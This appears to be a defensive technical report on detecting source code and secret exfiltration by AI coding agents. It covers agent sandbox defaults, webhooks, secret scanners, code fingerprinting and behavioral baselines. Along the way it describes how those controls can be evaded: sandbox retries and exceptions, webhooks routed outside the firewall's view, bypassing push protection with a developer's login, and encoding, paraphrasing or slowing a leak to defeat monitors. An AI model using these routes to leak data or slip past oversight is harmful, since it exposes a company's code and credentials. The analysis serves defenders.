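Some companies run a mirror, an internal server that keeps copies of public packages and fetches new ones on request. The firewall can then block the public registries for every machine except the mirror. The company also gets its own log of each package an agent requests, and can keep that log as long as it likes.

Installing a package reveals less than publishing one, but it can still leak data. If an agent requests a private package and the mirror can't find it, the mirror may query the public registry, revealing the package's name. Packages can also run code during installation, as the malicious versions of Nx did, and that code may make connections that bypass the mirror. The mirror needs internet access, so a company has to protect it from the agents that use it.

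#### Build logs and artifacts

An agent can start a build by pushing a change. The build machine then writes a log and may save artifacts (files such as compiled programs or test reports). On GitHub's hosted build machines, this data goes straight to GitHub's storage, and the company's network log shows only the small push that started the build. If the repository is public, outsiders can read the build log.

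Microsoft says that builds triggered by GitHub's cloud agent don't run until a person with write access approves them. That person can read the change first, but they have to notice that it would print or save something it shouldn't.

Artifacts can also come from the agent itself. Cloud agents from the coding-tool company Cursor upload screenshots, videos and log references for pull requests to Amazon's S3 storage service. Cursor's *Security & Network* tells customers to allow the exact address of Cursor's bucket, or storage area. A wildcard entry for S3 in the bucket's region would allow uploads to any bucket there, including an attacker's.

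#### Webhooks

An agent can send data to a webhook in two ways, which leave very different traces. The first is to post the data directly to a web address, such as one belonging to a Slack workspace. The request crosses the company's network, where a decrypting proxy can read the full address. Slack's webhook addresses contain a code for the workspace, so a defender can tell the company's workspace from someone else's.

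In the second, the agent adds a webhook to a GitHub repository, and GitHub then posts data to the outside address whenever something changes. The webhook entry in MITRE's *Exfiltration Over Web Service* (2023) describes adversaries linking a victim's online service to their own environment for repeated, automatic exfiltration. The company's network carries only the request that creates the webhook, because GitHub sends later deliveries directly to the outside address.

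A GitHub webhook for pushes delivers commit messages and the names of changed files, but not the files' contents. A webhook for issues and comments delivers their full text, so the amount leaked depends on which events the agent selects.

The best time to catch a webhook is when it is created. MITRE's *Detection Strategy for Exfiltration Over Webhook* (2025) recommends watching for new webhooks and flagging those that point to domains the company doesn't own. Most useful webhooks point to outside services, such as chat and project-tracking tools, so this rule needs a list of approved destinations. A company that hosts GitHub on its own servers can also route GitHub's outgoing webhooks through a company proxy.

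MITRE's other signs of webhook exfiltration include POST requests from command-line tools such as curl. These signs are more useful on an office worker's computer than on a coding agent's, because agents use curl for ordinary tests.

#### Model hubs

Hubs such as Hugging Face accept a model through their API and may send its large files to separate storage servers. A company that watches only traffic to huggingface.co could miss most of the uploaded data. The storage servers also hold other customers' models, so their hostnames don't show which account received the upload. Model weights are large, however, so the size of the transfer may make it detectable. If an agent only downloads models, a read-only token prevents it from uploading to the company's account, but it could still upload with someone else's token.

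### Network limits that coding agents ship with

The makers of coding agents have added network controls of their own, with very different default settings.

Claude Code's sandbox is off by default. Once someone turns it on, the list of allowed domains starts empty, and in the normal interactive mode Claude Code asks the developer when a command needs a new domain. Anthropic says the sandbox covers only shell commands. Claude Code's web-fetching tool runs outside it, as do hooks (commands that run automatically at set points) and local MCP servers (add-on programs that connect an agent to other tools and services). On Windows, the sandbox is available only if the developer runs Claude Code inside Microsoft's Linux environment.

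Commands can also run outside the sandbox without anyone deciding to disable it. If a component the sandbox requires is missing, Claude Code runs commands unsandboxed by default. When a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude may retry it outside. In most modes a person or a second model reviews the retry, but a rule that already allows the command lets it run without a prompt. Administrators can turn off both behaviors, and a defender who relies on the sandbox's limits should check that both are off.

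Codex is stricter by default and turns network access off. If a developer turns it on, commands get unrestricted outbound access unless the developer also enables a separate network proxy with its own list of domains, according to OpenAI's documentation. OpenAI also says the proxy can't fully prevent DNS rebinding, in which an outsider changes the IP address that a permitted domain name points to after the proxy has checked it.

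Codex can also send approval requests to a second AI model, which checks them for data exfiltration and other risks. This model checks only actions that already need approval, so it would not examine a push that the network rules allow.

OpenAI's *Agent internet access* explains that in the cloud version of Codex, setup scripts run with full internet access, and the agent then works offline unless the user changes the setting. OpenAI removes stored secrets before the agent starts. A user who wants the agent online can choose a preset list of 71 domains, which includes several channels through which an agent could leak data, such as github.com, gitlab.com, npmjs.org and pypi.org.

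GitHub's cloud agent has a firewall that is on by default. When the firewall blocks a request, GitHub adds a warning to the pull request with the blocked address and the command that made the request. The warning is unusually visible because it appears where someone is already reviewing the agent's work. But the firewall always allows the GitHub hosts that the agent needs, so a leak to GitHub itself may produce no warning. The firewall also doesn't cover MCP servers or setup steps, and GitHub acknowledges that sophisticated attacks may bypass it.

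In April 2026, GitHub gave organizations central control over the Copilot cloud agent's firewall (*Organization firewall settings for Copilot cloud agent*, 2026). By default, the firewall is still turned on or off separately for each repository, and repository administrators can add their own permitted addresses.

Cursor's cloud agents have open internet access by default and run commands without asking. Even in the strictest mode, they can reach Cursor's own services and code-hosting providers. A developer's personal setting overrides the team's default unless the company has an enterprise plan and locks the policy.

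None of these defaults would reliably distinguish Acme's two pushes. Anthropic warns in its guide to sandbox environments that any approach that allows outbound traffic can still leak data the agent can read. A company therefore has to restrict the agent's credentials as well as its destinations. In its deployment guide, Anthropic tells customers to make sure that agents with broad credentials for a permitted domain can't use that domain to send data out.

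### The costs of decryption and strict allowlists

A decrypting proxy works only if the programs on each machine trust its certificate. Some programs keep their own list of trusted certificates, and others accept only one particular certificate and stop working behind the proxy. Grok Build didn't restrict certificates this way, so cereblab could read its traffic. If an agent did, a company would have to either exempt it from decryption or block it.

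Strict rules also break ordinary work. OpenAI warns that finding the right domains for an allowlist can take trial and error, since a build may download files from many hosts and fail if one is missing. Limits on request types cause similar problems. *Codex CLI Network Proxy* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a read-only network mode in Codex that blocks POST requests even to permitted domains. This mode should stop a git push over HTTPS, which needs a POST request, but cloning or updating a repository over HTTPS normally needs one too.

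When a tool fails inside Claude Code's sandbox, the simplest fix is often to let it run outside. On a Mac, GitHub's command-line tool may reject certificates inside the sandbox, and Anthropic suggests exempting the tool. Git over SSH also fails inside the sandbox. Anthropic recommends switching to HTTPS, but a developer who has to keep SSH can exclude git's network commands from the sandbox, which lets those commands reach any host. A developer who makes both changes removes the sandbox's network filter from two of the main tools for sending data to GitHub. Administrators can lock the list of permitted domains, but Anthropic provides no equivalent lock on the exceptions in a developer's own settings.

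A decrypting proxy can also expose employees' personal messages, medical searches and bank logins to their employer. It handles the company's passwords and tokens in readable form, which makes it a valuable target for attackers. A company can reduce the privacy risk by decrypting only traffic to developer services, or by running agents in separate environments where nobody does personal browsing. Claude Code can also send traffic from its sandboxed commands through a company's proxy without affecting the developer's browser. Claude Code's built-in domain rules then stop applying to that traffic, so the proxy has to enforce them.

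Tenant restrictions also need exceptions. GitHub suggests exempting employees who use personal accounts to contribute to open-source projects, either through a separate network or by grouping their devices. The exemption removes the check that would stop those employees' agents from pushing private code to the same accounts.

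## Can content inspection recognize leaked secrets and source code?

A network record can show that an agent sent something to GitHub, and sometimes which repository received it. Content inspection examines what the agent sent. It recognizes many keys because the services that issue them often use a distinctive format, and it can reliably find copied source code. But it misses many passwords, and a match with private code doesn't show whether the code was going somewhere it shouldn't.

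### Patterns for known key formats

An access key for Amazon Web Services (AWS) usually starts with AKIA, followed by 16 capital letters and digits. A scanner can use a regular expression, a pattern that defines a set of strings, to find every string in this format. Gitleaks and TruffleHog, the two scanners that Apiiro ran on the leaked settings files, both use regular expressions.

A scanner needs a rule for each type of key, so it can miss keys from services its rules don't cover yet. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counts 1,275,105 leaked secrets for AI services in 2025, 81% more than the year before. It also reports that GitHub's checks are far more likely to miss keys from newer AI vendors. GitGuardian competes with GitHub in this market, but the claim is plausible because new vendors' keys need new rules.

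Even a good rule can fail because of the characters next to the key. Mishra (2026), in *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection*, generated keys from a scanner's own rules and placed them in twelve settings where keys appear in real code. When certain common punctuation came straight after the key, Gitleaks missed six of the nine key types it could otherwise detect. In Mishra's own scanner, the rule for SendGrid, an email service, missed about one key in 64 purely because of the key's last character. TruffleHog did not have this weakness, but it recognized only six of the ten key types in the test when each key appeared alone.

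Developers usually test a new rule on one or two keys written the same way, so their tests don't reveal such gaps. Mishra's full test suite ran in under 20 seconds.

### Entropy

Many passwords and tokens have no fixed format. Some scanners therefore look for strings that seem random, since people rarely type random characters by hand. The usual measure is Shannon entropy, which describes how evenly a string uses its characters:

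H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the string made up of character i, and the sum runs over each distinct character in the string. The result is in bits per character. A string that repeats one letter scores 0, and one that uses all 16 hexadecimal digits (0–9 and a–f) equally often scores 4, the maximum for hexadecimal.

This measure has trouble with git's commit names. Git traditionally names each commit with 40 hexadecimal digits, which it calculates from the commit's contents using a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short, random-looking string. These names are harmless and appear throughout logs and project files.

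| String | What it is | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 9f3a07c4e1b97d2f50a9c36be84f19d7729ac05e | An invented secret | 3.89 |
| e83c5163316f89bfbde7d9ab23ca2e25604af290 | The name of the first commit in git's own code | 3.91 |

In the secret, the digit 9 makes up 5 of the 40 characters, so it contributes −(5/40) × log₂(5/40) = 0.375 bits. Adding the contributions of all 16 digits gives 3.89 bits. The commit name scores slightly higher, so any threshold low enough to flag the secret also flags the commit name. Both strings have the same length and use the same digits, so a pattern can't separate them either.

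Scanners often look for nearby words to tell such strings apart. *A Comparative Study of Software Secrets Reporting by Secret Detection Tools* (Basak, Cox and colleagues, 2023) describes a rule for keys to Strava, a fitness app, that accepts any 40 lowercase letters and digits. Every full commit name fits that pattern, so the rule also requires the word "strava" within 40 characters. Nearby words can also cause false alarms. TruffleHog reported part of a web address in GitLab's documentation as a GitLab token because the address contained the word "gitlab".

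Commit names cause many false alarms. *Argus* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) ran TruffleHog on copies of public repositories from three hosting services. Supposed GitHub and GitLab tokens made up 72.4% of its findings, and many of these were commit names or default settings. Reviewers examined a random sample of 2,000 findings and judged fewer than 3.4% to be real secrets.

### Checking whether a key works

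A scanner can test a suspected key by using it to log in to the service that issued it. The request should change nothing, and might only look up which account the key belongs to. The service would accept a live key but reject a commit hash that the scanner had mistaken for one.

A failed check is less informative. The key may work only inside the company's network, or the scanner may not know which service it belongs to. According to GitGuardian, teams that prioritize only the secrets they can validate miss 46% of critical ones.

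The check is most useful for deciding which leaks to fix first, because leaked secrets can stay dangerous for years. When GitGuardian retested leaked secrets that had worked in 2022, more than 64% still worked in January 2026.

### Matching a register of the company's own secrets

A company can also keep a register of the passwords and keys it has issued and scan outgoing text for them. To avoid creating a readable list of every secret, it can store only a hash of each one, calculated with a private key that makes the hashes hard to reverse by guessing. The scanner hashes each candidate string in the same way and looks for a match in the register.

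Exact matching can catch passwords that look like ordinary words, which both scanners often missed in the leaked settings files. A match on a long, random registered secret is almost certainly not a coincidence. But a short password such as "summer" would often match harmless text, so a company would have to leave it out of the registered secrets or replace it with a stronger one.

Checking against the register will miss any secret that nobody has entered. A developer might create a token in the morning and give it to an agent that afternoon, before anyone adds it to the register.

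### Fingerprints for source code

Comparing whole files is a poor way to find copied code, because changing a single character produces a different hash. Document fingerprinting can find partial copies. Schleimer, Wilkerson and Aiken, in *Winnowing* (2003), describe a method that their plagiarism checker, MOSS, uses mainly on programming assignments. It works as follows:

1. Remove unimportant differences, such as spaces and capital letters. The paper's example, "A do run run run, a do run run", becomes a string of 21 letters.
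2. List every run of k characters. With k = 5, the example has 17 runs, starting with "adoru", "dorun" and "orunr".
3. Hash each run to a number. The paper's invented hashes begin 77, 74, 42, 17, 98, 50, 17.
4. Slide a window across the hashes, w at a time, and keep the smallest hash in each window. If two are equally small, keep the one on the right.

With w = 4, the first window in the example contains 77, 74, 42 and 17, so the method keeps 17. The next two windows contain the same 17 and add nothing. The window after those contains 17, 98, 50 and another 17, so the method also keeps the new 17. In total, it keeps five of the example's 17 hashes, and these are the document's fingerprints.

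The method guarantees that two documents sharing a stretch of at least w + k − 1 characters also share at least one fingerprint. In the example, that is 4 + 5 − 1 = 8 characters, which contain exactly four runs of five and so fill one window. That window holds the same four hashes in both documents, so the method keeps the same hash from each. Stretches shorter than k characters don't produce a match, except in the rare case that two different runs have the same hash, so common words and short idioms cause no alarms.

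A simpler method keeps only the hashes divisible by a fixed number, but it offers no such guarantee. When Schleimer and colleagues tried it on 500,000 web pages, it left a stretch of 29,983 characters without a fingerprint.

Winnowing the same pages with k = 50 and w = 100 kept only about 2% of the hashes, while guaranteeing a match on any shared stretch of 149 characters, or about four lines of code. At that rate, a million lines of 40 characters would produce about 800,000 fingerprints. These would take up roughly 6.4 megabytes at eight bytes each, which is small enough for a company to index all of its private code.

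Schleimer and colleagues report that MOSS appeared to produce no false positives. A company looking for leaks should expect more unwanted matches, because its private repositories also contain open-source libraries and standard license texts. Unless it removed this public code and text from the index, an agent that contributed to one of those libraries would trigger an alarm.

### Trained classifiers

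A trained classifier learns from labelled examples what secrets look like and what kind of text surrounds them. OpenAI released one, Privacy Filter, that is small enough to run on a laptop. It labels each piece of a text as harmless or as one of eight kinds of sensitive data, including secrets (De Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026, *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter*).

The classifier relies heavily on context. In OpenAI's tests on artificial sentences, it recognized 71% of secrets when a phrase such as "this is my password" came before them, but only 36% when they appeared alone. OpenAI acknowledges that the classifier can miss unfamiliar key formats and flag harmless hashes and sample keys.

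Other systems use patterns to find candidates and a language model to judge them. Rahman, Wahab and colleagues (2025), in *Secret Breach Detection in Source Code with Large Language Models*, gave the model a window of 200 characters around each candidate. Argus, which Wang and colleagues built, checks the string for placeholders such as "username", reads the surrounding text, and if necessary can also look for other files in the project that use the string. A private key that the payment code loads is probably real, while a similar key in a tutorial may be an example.

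The language model in these systems can only reject candidates. If the patterns miss a secret, the model never sees it.

### Where to inspect

Many teams scan changes on the developer's machine before git records a commit. Catching a secret at this point keeps it out of the project's history, where it would remain even if a later commit deleted it. But the scan runs on the machine where the agent works, and git lets whoever makes a commit skip it. GitHub also made its scanner available inside AI coding agents in March 2026, according to *GitHub Adds 37 New Secret Detectors in March* (2026). An agent can use the scanner to check its own work, but defenders can't rely on this because the agent may not run it.

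A decrypting proxy can inspect traffic from every program that uses it, but git pushes are hard for it to read. Git puts the new material into a packfile, compresses each item, and often sends only the differences from versions that the receiving repository already has. To search for a leaked key, the proxy would have to unpack the packfile, and for any file sent as differences, it would also need the earlier version. The hosting server has the earlier versions and can reconstruct the files before it accepts the push, so it is a better place to inspect git traffic.

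Proxies are better suited to comments and webhooks, which programs usually send as ordinary text, and to package uploads, which usually contain complete files in a compressed archive. Programs log in by sending tokens, so the proxy has to allow a GitHub token in the login field of a request to GitHub but flag the same token in the text of a comment.

There is little published evidence on how well inspecting live traffic works. *SecretSifter* (2026) describes a web traffic scanner that its developer tested on one organization's applications. The developer had written several of the scanner's rules with prior knowledge of the secrets found there, and the paper cautions that the recall figures may not carry over to other organizations.

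The hosting server's weakness is that the company controls only its own repositories there. If an agent pushes to a stranger's repository, the company depends on whatever inspection the host or the stranger has turned on.

### GitHub's push protection

GitHub inspects pushes on its servers with a feature called push protection. When it finds a secret of a supported type, it rejects the push and shows the sender what it found and where. The sender can remove the secret or bypass the block by giving a reason, such as that the secret is for testing or that the match is a false positive.

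GitHub's *Push protection* describes two forms of the feature. The first protects particular repositories and is off until a company with GitHub's Secret Protection product turns it on. The company then receives an alert whenever someone bypasses a block, which anyone with write access to the repository can do by default. The second form belongs to a user's account and covers pushes to public repositories. GitHub began turning it on for everyone in February 2024, according to *Keeping secrets out of public repositories* (2024). Bypassing this form produces no alert unless the repository has its own protection.

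When an agent tries to push a key to a public repository in a developer's personal account, GitHub blocks the push if it recognizes the key, without the employer having to do anything. But if the developer bypasses the block, or the agent does so with the developer's login, the employer may never find out. If the agent instead pushes the key to an outsider's private repository, GitHub's account-level push protection doesn't apply, and the outsider has no reason to turn on repository-level protection.

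GitHub's push protection blocks only the types of secret it can detect with few false positives, so that developers know a block is worth investigating, according to *Push protection is generally available and free for all public repositories* (2023). Microsoft's *Examine GitHub Push Protection* adds that the criteria for blocking are stricter than those for GitHub's ordinary secret scanning, which reports secrets already in a repository. A password with no fixed format is therefore likely to get through.

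GitHub says that push protection blocks several secrets every minute, and that more than 39 million secrets leaked across its service in 2024. If "several" means five, push protection blocks about 2.6 million a year, a small fraction of the number that leaked. The comparison is rough because many of the 39 million may be of types that push protection doesn't try to block.

GitGuardian's counts show a similar gap in public commits. It found 28.6 million new secrets in 2025, the first full year in which GitHub protected public pushes by default. That was 34% more than in 2024, but the number of public commits grew by about 43%, so the number of secrets per commit fell slightly. Push protection may have contributed to the fall, but these totals can't show that.

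GitHub's *Enhanced push protection features for developers and organizations* describes a report that a company can use to monitor how many secrets GitHub blocked and how many of those blocks its developers bypassed. An increase in bypasses after a team adopts coding agents would be worth investigating.

### How accurate are secret scanners?

In the best-known comparison, now three years old, Basak and colleagues ran nine scanners on SecretBench, a collection of 818 public repositories with 15,084 real secrets labelled by hand. No scanner had both high precision and high recall. GitHub's scanner had the highest precision, at 75%, but found only 36% of the distinct secrets. Gitleaks found 88%, but more than half of its alarms were false. SpectralOps, a commercial product that uses machine learning, found 67%, but only about 0.3% of its more than 1.5 million alarms were correct.

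GitHub cites the 75% precision figure in its publicity, but its scanner missed nearly two thirds of the secrets in the same study. Push protection's recall may have been lower still, because it applies stricter criteria than the ordinary scanner used in the test. GitHub has added many detectors since then, so its current recall could be considerably better. GitGuardian, which criticizes the gaps in GitHub's protection, had a precision of 19% and a recall of 46% in the same study.

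Later tests give very different results, even for the same scanner:

| Test | Detector | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basak and colleagues: 818 public repositories | GitHub | 75% | 36% |
| | Gitleaks | 46% | 88% |
| | TruffleHog | 6% | 52% |
| Rahman and colleagues: 3,000 candidates, half of them secrets | Llama 3.1 8B, trained for the task | 99.7% | 97.5% |
| Wang and colleagues: 97 candidates | Gitleaks | 79% | 46% |
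| | Argus, using GPT-4o | 96% | 95% |
| Mishra: 400 generated keys, 700 harmless items | Gitleaks | 100% | 80–90% |
| | TruffleHog | 100% | 60% |
| De Bourcy and colleagues: code with labelled credentials | OpenAI Privacy Filter | 75% | 96.5% |

Gitleaks' precision ranges from 46% to 100% across tests, mainly because the tests contain different harmless material. Mishra's test used generated items, which included little of the documentation and sample settings that cause false alarms in real projects. Mishra's own scanner raised the most false alarms in that test but the fewest when Mishra scanned 292,527 lines of real code, although all ten of its findings there were false.

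Detection can also depend on how the secrets are arranged. TruffleHog detected no AWS keys when each appeared alone in a file, but it detected all of them when the file also contained the matching second half of the login. Mishra declines to rank the three scanners because each detected either all or none of the keys of a given type, so the 400 keys provide only ten independent comparisons.

The language-model results look much better, but they need some adjustment because half of the candidates in Rahman and colleagues' test were secrets. In Wang and colleagues' sample, fewer than 3.4% of TruffleHog's findings were real. The trained model found 1,463 of 1,500 secrets and wrongly flagged 4 of 1,500 harmless strings. If it made errors at the same rates on candidates of which 3.4% were real, its precision would be about 93%, which would still be a large improvement for whoever reads the alarms.

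Recall is harder to adjust. The candidates in Rahman and colleagues' test also came from SecretBench, which was built by searching for 761 patterns. The model's 97.5% recall counts only secrets that those patterns found, and nobody knows how many they missed. Also, only 4,457 of the 15,084 secrets in SecretBench are distinct. If copies of one secret ended up in both the training and test sets, the model's score would be too high.

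Argus has a similar limitation because its test set came from TruffleHog's findings. The set contained fewer than 60 real secrets, so each one that Argus missed lowered its recall by almost two percentage points.

Language models can be inaccurate or slow scanners. Without special training or examples, the small models that Rahman and colleagues tested did little better than chance. *Can Open-Source LLM Agents Replace Static Application Security Testing Tools?* (2026) describes small open models that reported ordinary programming constants, such as the name of a weekday, as secrets and took 30 to 90 seconds per file on a local server. The trained model in Rahman and colleagues' test needed about 0.2 seconds per candidate. Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o both date from 2024, so current models would probably do better.

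### Why a match with company code isn't enough

A working password rarely belongs in any repository, so finding one in a push is a problem even if the push goes to the right place. Source code is different, because a company's developers and agents are supposed to push company code all day.

In the earlier example, Acme's agent pushed the billing project to Acme's repository and later to an outsider's. Both pushes contain the same code, so they match the same fingerprints. If agents make 1,000 pushes of company code in a week and 20 go to the wrong repository, a fingerprint detector flags all 1,000. Its recall is 100%, but its precision is 2%, the same as the base rate.

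The match is useful only if the defender also checks where the code is going. Acme could list the repositories that may receive billing code and raise an alarm when the code goes anywhere else. The list would need to cover internal repositories too, since some hold code that only certain employees may read. Acme would also need to add an entry whenever it decides to publish a project as open source.

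Combining content and destination checks is difficult in practice because different parties hold the information. A decrypting proxy can see the destination address but has trouble reading the packfile. The hosting server can read the files but lacks the company's index of private code and its list of approved destinations. A program on the agent's machine could check both content and destination before each push, as long as the agent can't switch it off.

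Fingerprints are easier to use for searching public repositories after a leak. A match is strong evidence of a leak because private code in a stranger's public repository is probably there without permission. But the search comes too late to prevent the leak, and it misses copies in private repositories.

### Content that no longer matches

All of these methods depend on the characters that leave the company, so they can fail when an agent changes the characters but keeps the information. *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026) notes that encoding, paraphrasing, and spreading a leak over many messages can all defeat checks on an agent's output.

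Secrets and code differ in how much they can be altered and still be useful. A key is useful only if the recipient can recover every character, so an agent can re-encode it but can't usefully summarize it. A scanner can reverse common encodings before it looks for a match, but only those its developers anticipated. Mishra did not test encoded secrets but expects they would reveal more defects in scanners. OpenAI's tests of its classifier on oddly formatted text give some idea of the effect. Recall across all kinds of sensitive data fell as low as 63%, although some format changes made little difference.

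Code can keep much of its value even when none of the original text remains. A competitor could learn how a pricing algorithm works from a summary in plain English or a translation into another programming language. Winnowing can still match code with renamed variables if the defender replaces every name with the same letter before hashing, but a translation or summary may not share any long stretch of text with the original. A classifier trained to find passwords is unlikely to flag either.

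An agent can transform content in this way without trying to hide anything. For example, when it reports a bug to the maintainers of an outside library, it may explain in its own words what the company's private code does. Secrets can also appear outside program code. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) describes credentials written into the plain-language instructions that agents follow, which scanners built for program code don't check.

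A scanner that checks only text cannot inspect images such as the screenshots that Glow found. Some products can read text in images, including a commercial scanner that Basak and colleagues tested and gave a pseudonym at the vendor's request. This would help detect a password or customer record in a screenshot, but it would not help much with an unreleased feature, where the confidential part is the visual design.

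## Can a record of normal behavior show that an agent is leaking?

A behavioral baseline compares what an agent does today with what it usually does. Because this doesn't depend on what a secret or source file looks like, it could catch a leak that content inspection misses when the agent has translated or summarized the data. Baselines are good at detecting very large transfers and destinations that an agent has never used, but poor at detecting one small leak among dozens of similar pushes. An agent's normal behavior can also change overnight. In a November 2026 test, checking an agent's actions against its task caught far more hijacked actions than checking them against its past behavior.

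### From features to a score

To build a baseline, a defender chooses features, which are measurements of behavior. For a coding agent, these might include the files it reads, the repositories it touches, the bytes it sends, any new destinations it contacts and the time of day it is active. The defender records these features over a training period and fits a statistical model to them. The model scores each new hour or day by how much it differs from the training period, and a score above a chosen threshold raises an alarm.

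*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) tested several such models on a simulated 200-person company based on Google's public descriptions of its systems. One model summarized each hour by features such as the number of refused requests, the number of distinct destinations, the bytes moved, and the share of activity before 7 a.m. or after 8 p.m. It raised an alarm when an hour scored above 99.5% of the training hours, so about one hour in 200 would trigger it even if nobody's behavior changed.

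The simplest score for a single feature is the z-score:

z = (x − μ) / σ

Here x is today's value, μ is the average over the training period, and σ is the standard deviation, which measures how much the value usually varies. By a common rule of thumb, a z-score above 3 is unusual.

### One leaking push among forty

Suppose Acme's agent averages 40 pushes a day, with a standard deviation of 25 because some days have many small tasks and others have one long one. One day, after its usual 40 pushes, it makes a 41st to an outsider's repository. The z-score is (41 − 40) / 25 = 0.04. An alarm threshold of 3 corresponds to 115 pushes, so on an average day the agent could leak 75 times without exceeding it.

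Waiting for more data hardly helps. If the agent leaked once every day, its daily average would rise by one push. If the days are independent, an average over n days has a standard deviation of 25/√n, so the rise would reach three standard deviations only after 75² = 5,625 days, or more than 15 years.

Other features could reveal the same push immediately:

| Feature | The agent's history | The leaking push | z-score |
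|---|---|---|---|
| Pushes per day | Average 40, standard deviation 25 | The 41st that day | 0.04 |
| Hour of the day | Pushes at all hours | 3 a.m. | Near 0 |
| Size | Typically about 4 KB | 12 MB, the project's whole history | 5.8 |
| Repository | The same three for two months | A fourth | Not applicable, since the agent has never used it |

The score for size uses the logarithm of the byte count, because otherwise a few huge pushes would inflate the standard deviation. In this example, the base-10 logarithm averages 3.6 with a standard deviation of 0.6. The logarithm of 12 million is 7.08, so the z-score is (7.08 − 3.6) / 0.6 = 5.8.

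Checking the size and destination of pushes would not detect an agent that leaked a 40-character token inside a normal push to a public repository it already uses. The token would increase the push from about 4,000 bytes to 4,040, a shift of 0.007 standard deviations.

A new repository is the clearest sign in the table, but a defender can see it only with a decrypting proxy or a good record of the agent's commands and git settings. Ordinary work also involves new repositories, so a defender can reduce false alarms by looking for ones that are new to the whole company.

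Some features need a separate baseline for each hour of the day. Canale's simulation included 39 bulk thefts, such as copying an entire database table, and at first every detector with a manageable number of false alarms missed all of them. Canale then added z-scores that compared each volume with the same hour on other days, and these found 29 of the 39 without adding false alarms. A version that ignored the hour found 24 and raised ten false alarms, all from backup traffic at night, when backups ran at about 30 times their daytime level. Canale added the hourly baselines after the first detectors had missed these thefts, so the result doesn't show how well they would find other kinds of theft. They should suit an agent that runs on a schedule better than one that a developer starts at random times.

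### Combining several features

A day can be unusual even if every feature is within its normal range. The Mahalanobis distance measures this:

D = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

Here x is the list of today's features and μ is the list of their averages. The covariance matrix Σ records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. For two features with z-scores z₁ and z₂ and correlation ρ, the formula becomes:

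D² = (z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − ρ²)

Suppose the two features are the lines of code an agent edits and the bytes it pushes, with a correlation of 0.9. On a busy day, both might be 1.5 standard deviations above average. The squared Mahalanobis distance is then D² = 0.45 / 0.19 = 2.4, so D is only 1.5. On another day, the agent edits less than usual (z₁ = −1.5) but pushes more than usual (z₂ = 1.5). Then D² = 8.55 / 0.19 = 45, and D is 6.7. Neither feature would raise an alarm by itself, but an agent that edits little and pushes a lot may be pushing something other than its own work.

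An isolation forest instead splits the training data repeatedly, choosing a feature and a cut-off value at random each time, until each observation is alone. Unusual observations tend to need far fewer splits than ordinary ones. The method repeats this process many times and scores each observation by the average number of splits needed to isolate it.

Sequence models use the order of actions. Canale's version learned which actions usually follow each pair of actions, and flagged any action that was not among the ten most likely. It could flag an agent that reads a password file and then immediately opens a web connection, if that order was rare, but it had no information about the time between them. Larger models learn longer patterns. *User-Based Sequential Modeling with Transformer Encoders for Insider Threat Detection* (2025) trains one only on normal behavior, so it needs no examples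 of theft.

Defenders can also combine several weak signals about the same person or machine, which Canale calls fusion. Each signal has a weight w between 0 and 1 and raises the risk score r to 1 − (1 − r)(1 − w). If a new destination and a large upload each have a weight of 0.5, the first raises the score from 0 to 0.5 and the second to 0.75, above Canale's alarm threshold of 0.7. The score halves every six hours, so if the upload came six hours after the first contact, it would reach only 0.625. An attacker who spreads out the steps, or an agent that works slowly, could therefore stay below the threshold.

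### Tests on simulated office workers

Companies rarely share records of their employees' behavior, so researchers mostly test baselines on the CERT datasets, which simulate an organization's logs over about 500 days. *Bridging the Gap* (Glasser and Lindauer, 2013) describes the simulation. Each imaginary employee has a personality, friends, interests and a level of job satisfaction, all of which affect the logs. A few employees act out threat scenarios written with help from counter-intelligence experts. In one scenario, an employee becomes unhappy and less punctual after layoffs in their group, and uploads company documents to Dropbox.

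Malicious activity is very rare in this data. *Insight-LLM* (2025) counts 7,316 malicious activities among the 32.8 million in version r4.2, or about one in 4,500. They come from 70 of the 1,000 employees. Version r5.2 has 99 malicious insiders among 2,000 employees, and r6.2 has five among 4,000.

A detector that flagged nothing would be right about 99.98% of the activities in r4.2, so 97% accuracy, which researchers have reported for a deep-learning detector on CERT data, says little by itself. Canale's results on r4.2 are more useful because they include false alarms:

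| Detector | Insiders found | False alarms per day | Precision | Insiders found within 10 false alarms per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baselines for each user and device | 89% | 291 | 0.5% | 53% |
| Isolation forest | 17% | 23 | 0.7% | 13% |
| Sequence model | 100% | 12,399 | 0.1% | 1% |
| Fusion of weak signals | 46% | 1.5 | 12% | 46% |

The sequence model found every insider, but it raised about 12 false alarms per employee per day. Fusion missed more than half of them, but it was the only method with a workload a small security team could handle.

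The small number of insiders also makes it hard to train and test detectors. *Insider Threat Detection Using GCN and Bi-LSTM* (2025) had 339 malicious sequences and 172,970 normal ones to train on in r6.2, and all 339 came from at most five simulated people. *MambaITD* (2025) added artificial examples of insider behavior to its training data and used 80% of employees' days for training and 20% for testing. If that split was random, days from the same insider could appear in both sets, and the detector might recognize the person instead of the theft. *Insight-LLM* reduced this problem by training on data from 2010 and testing on data from 2011.

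Even a perfect score would be weak evidence about coding agents. Glasser and Lindauer warn that their data can show only that a detector finds threats matching the designers' models of normal and malicious behavior. The data can confirm that a detector picks out the heaviest users of USB drives, for example, but not that heavy users are more likely to be thieves. The logs cover logons, removable drives, web browsing, email and files, but not git or package registries. A push to GitHub doesn't stand out in a developer's history the way an upload to Dropbox may in an office worker's.

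The simulated workers in the CERT data also do little on weekends, when Canale measured their activity at about 5–6% of the weekday level. The figure is 68% in real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, where some accounts belong to automated programs. A detector that learned from CERT to treat weekend work as suspicious would probably flag most agents.

### Tests on real records

Canale also ran the detectors on the Los Alamos records, which contain 1.05 billion logins over 58 days. They include 169 scored cases of activity by a red team (testers who imitate attackers). Baselines found 37% of the cases while raising 32,000 false alarms a day. With a limit of 100 false alarms a day, only a more complex form of fusion detected anything, and its single alert covered 19 of the 169 cases.

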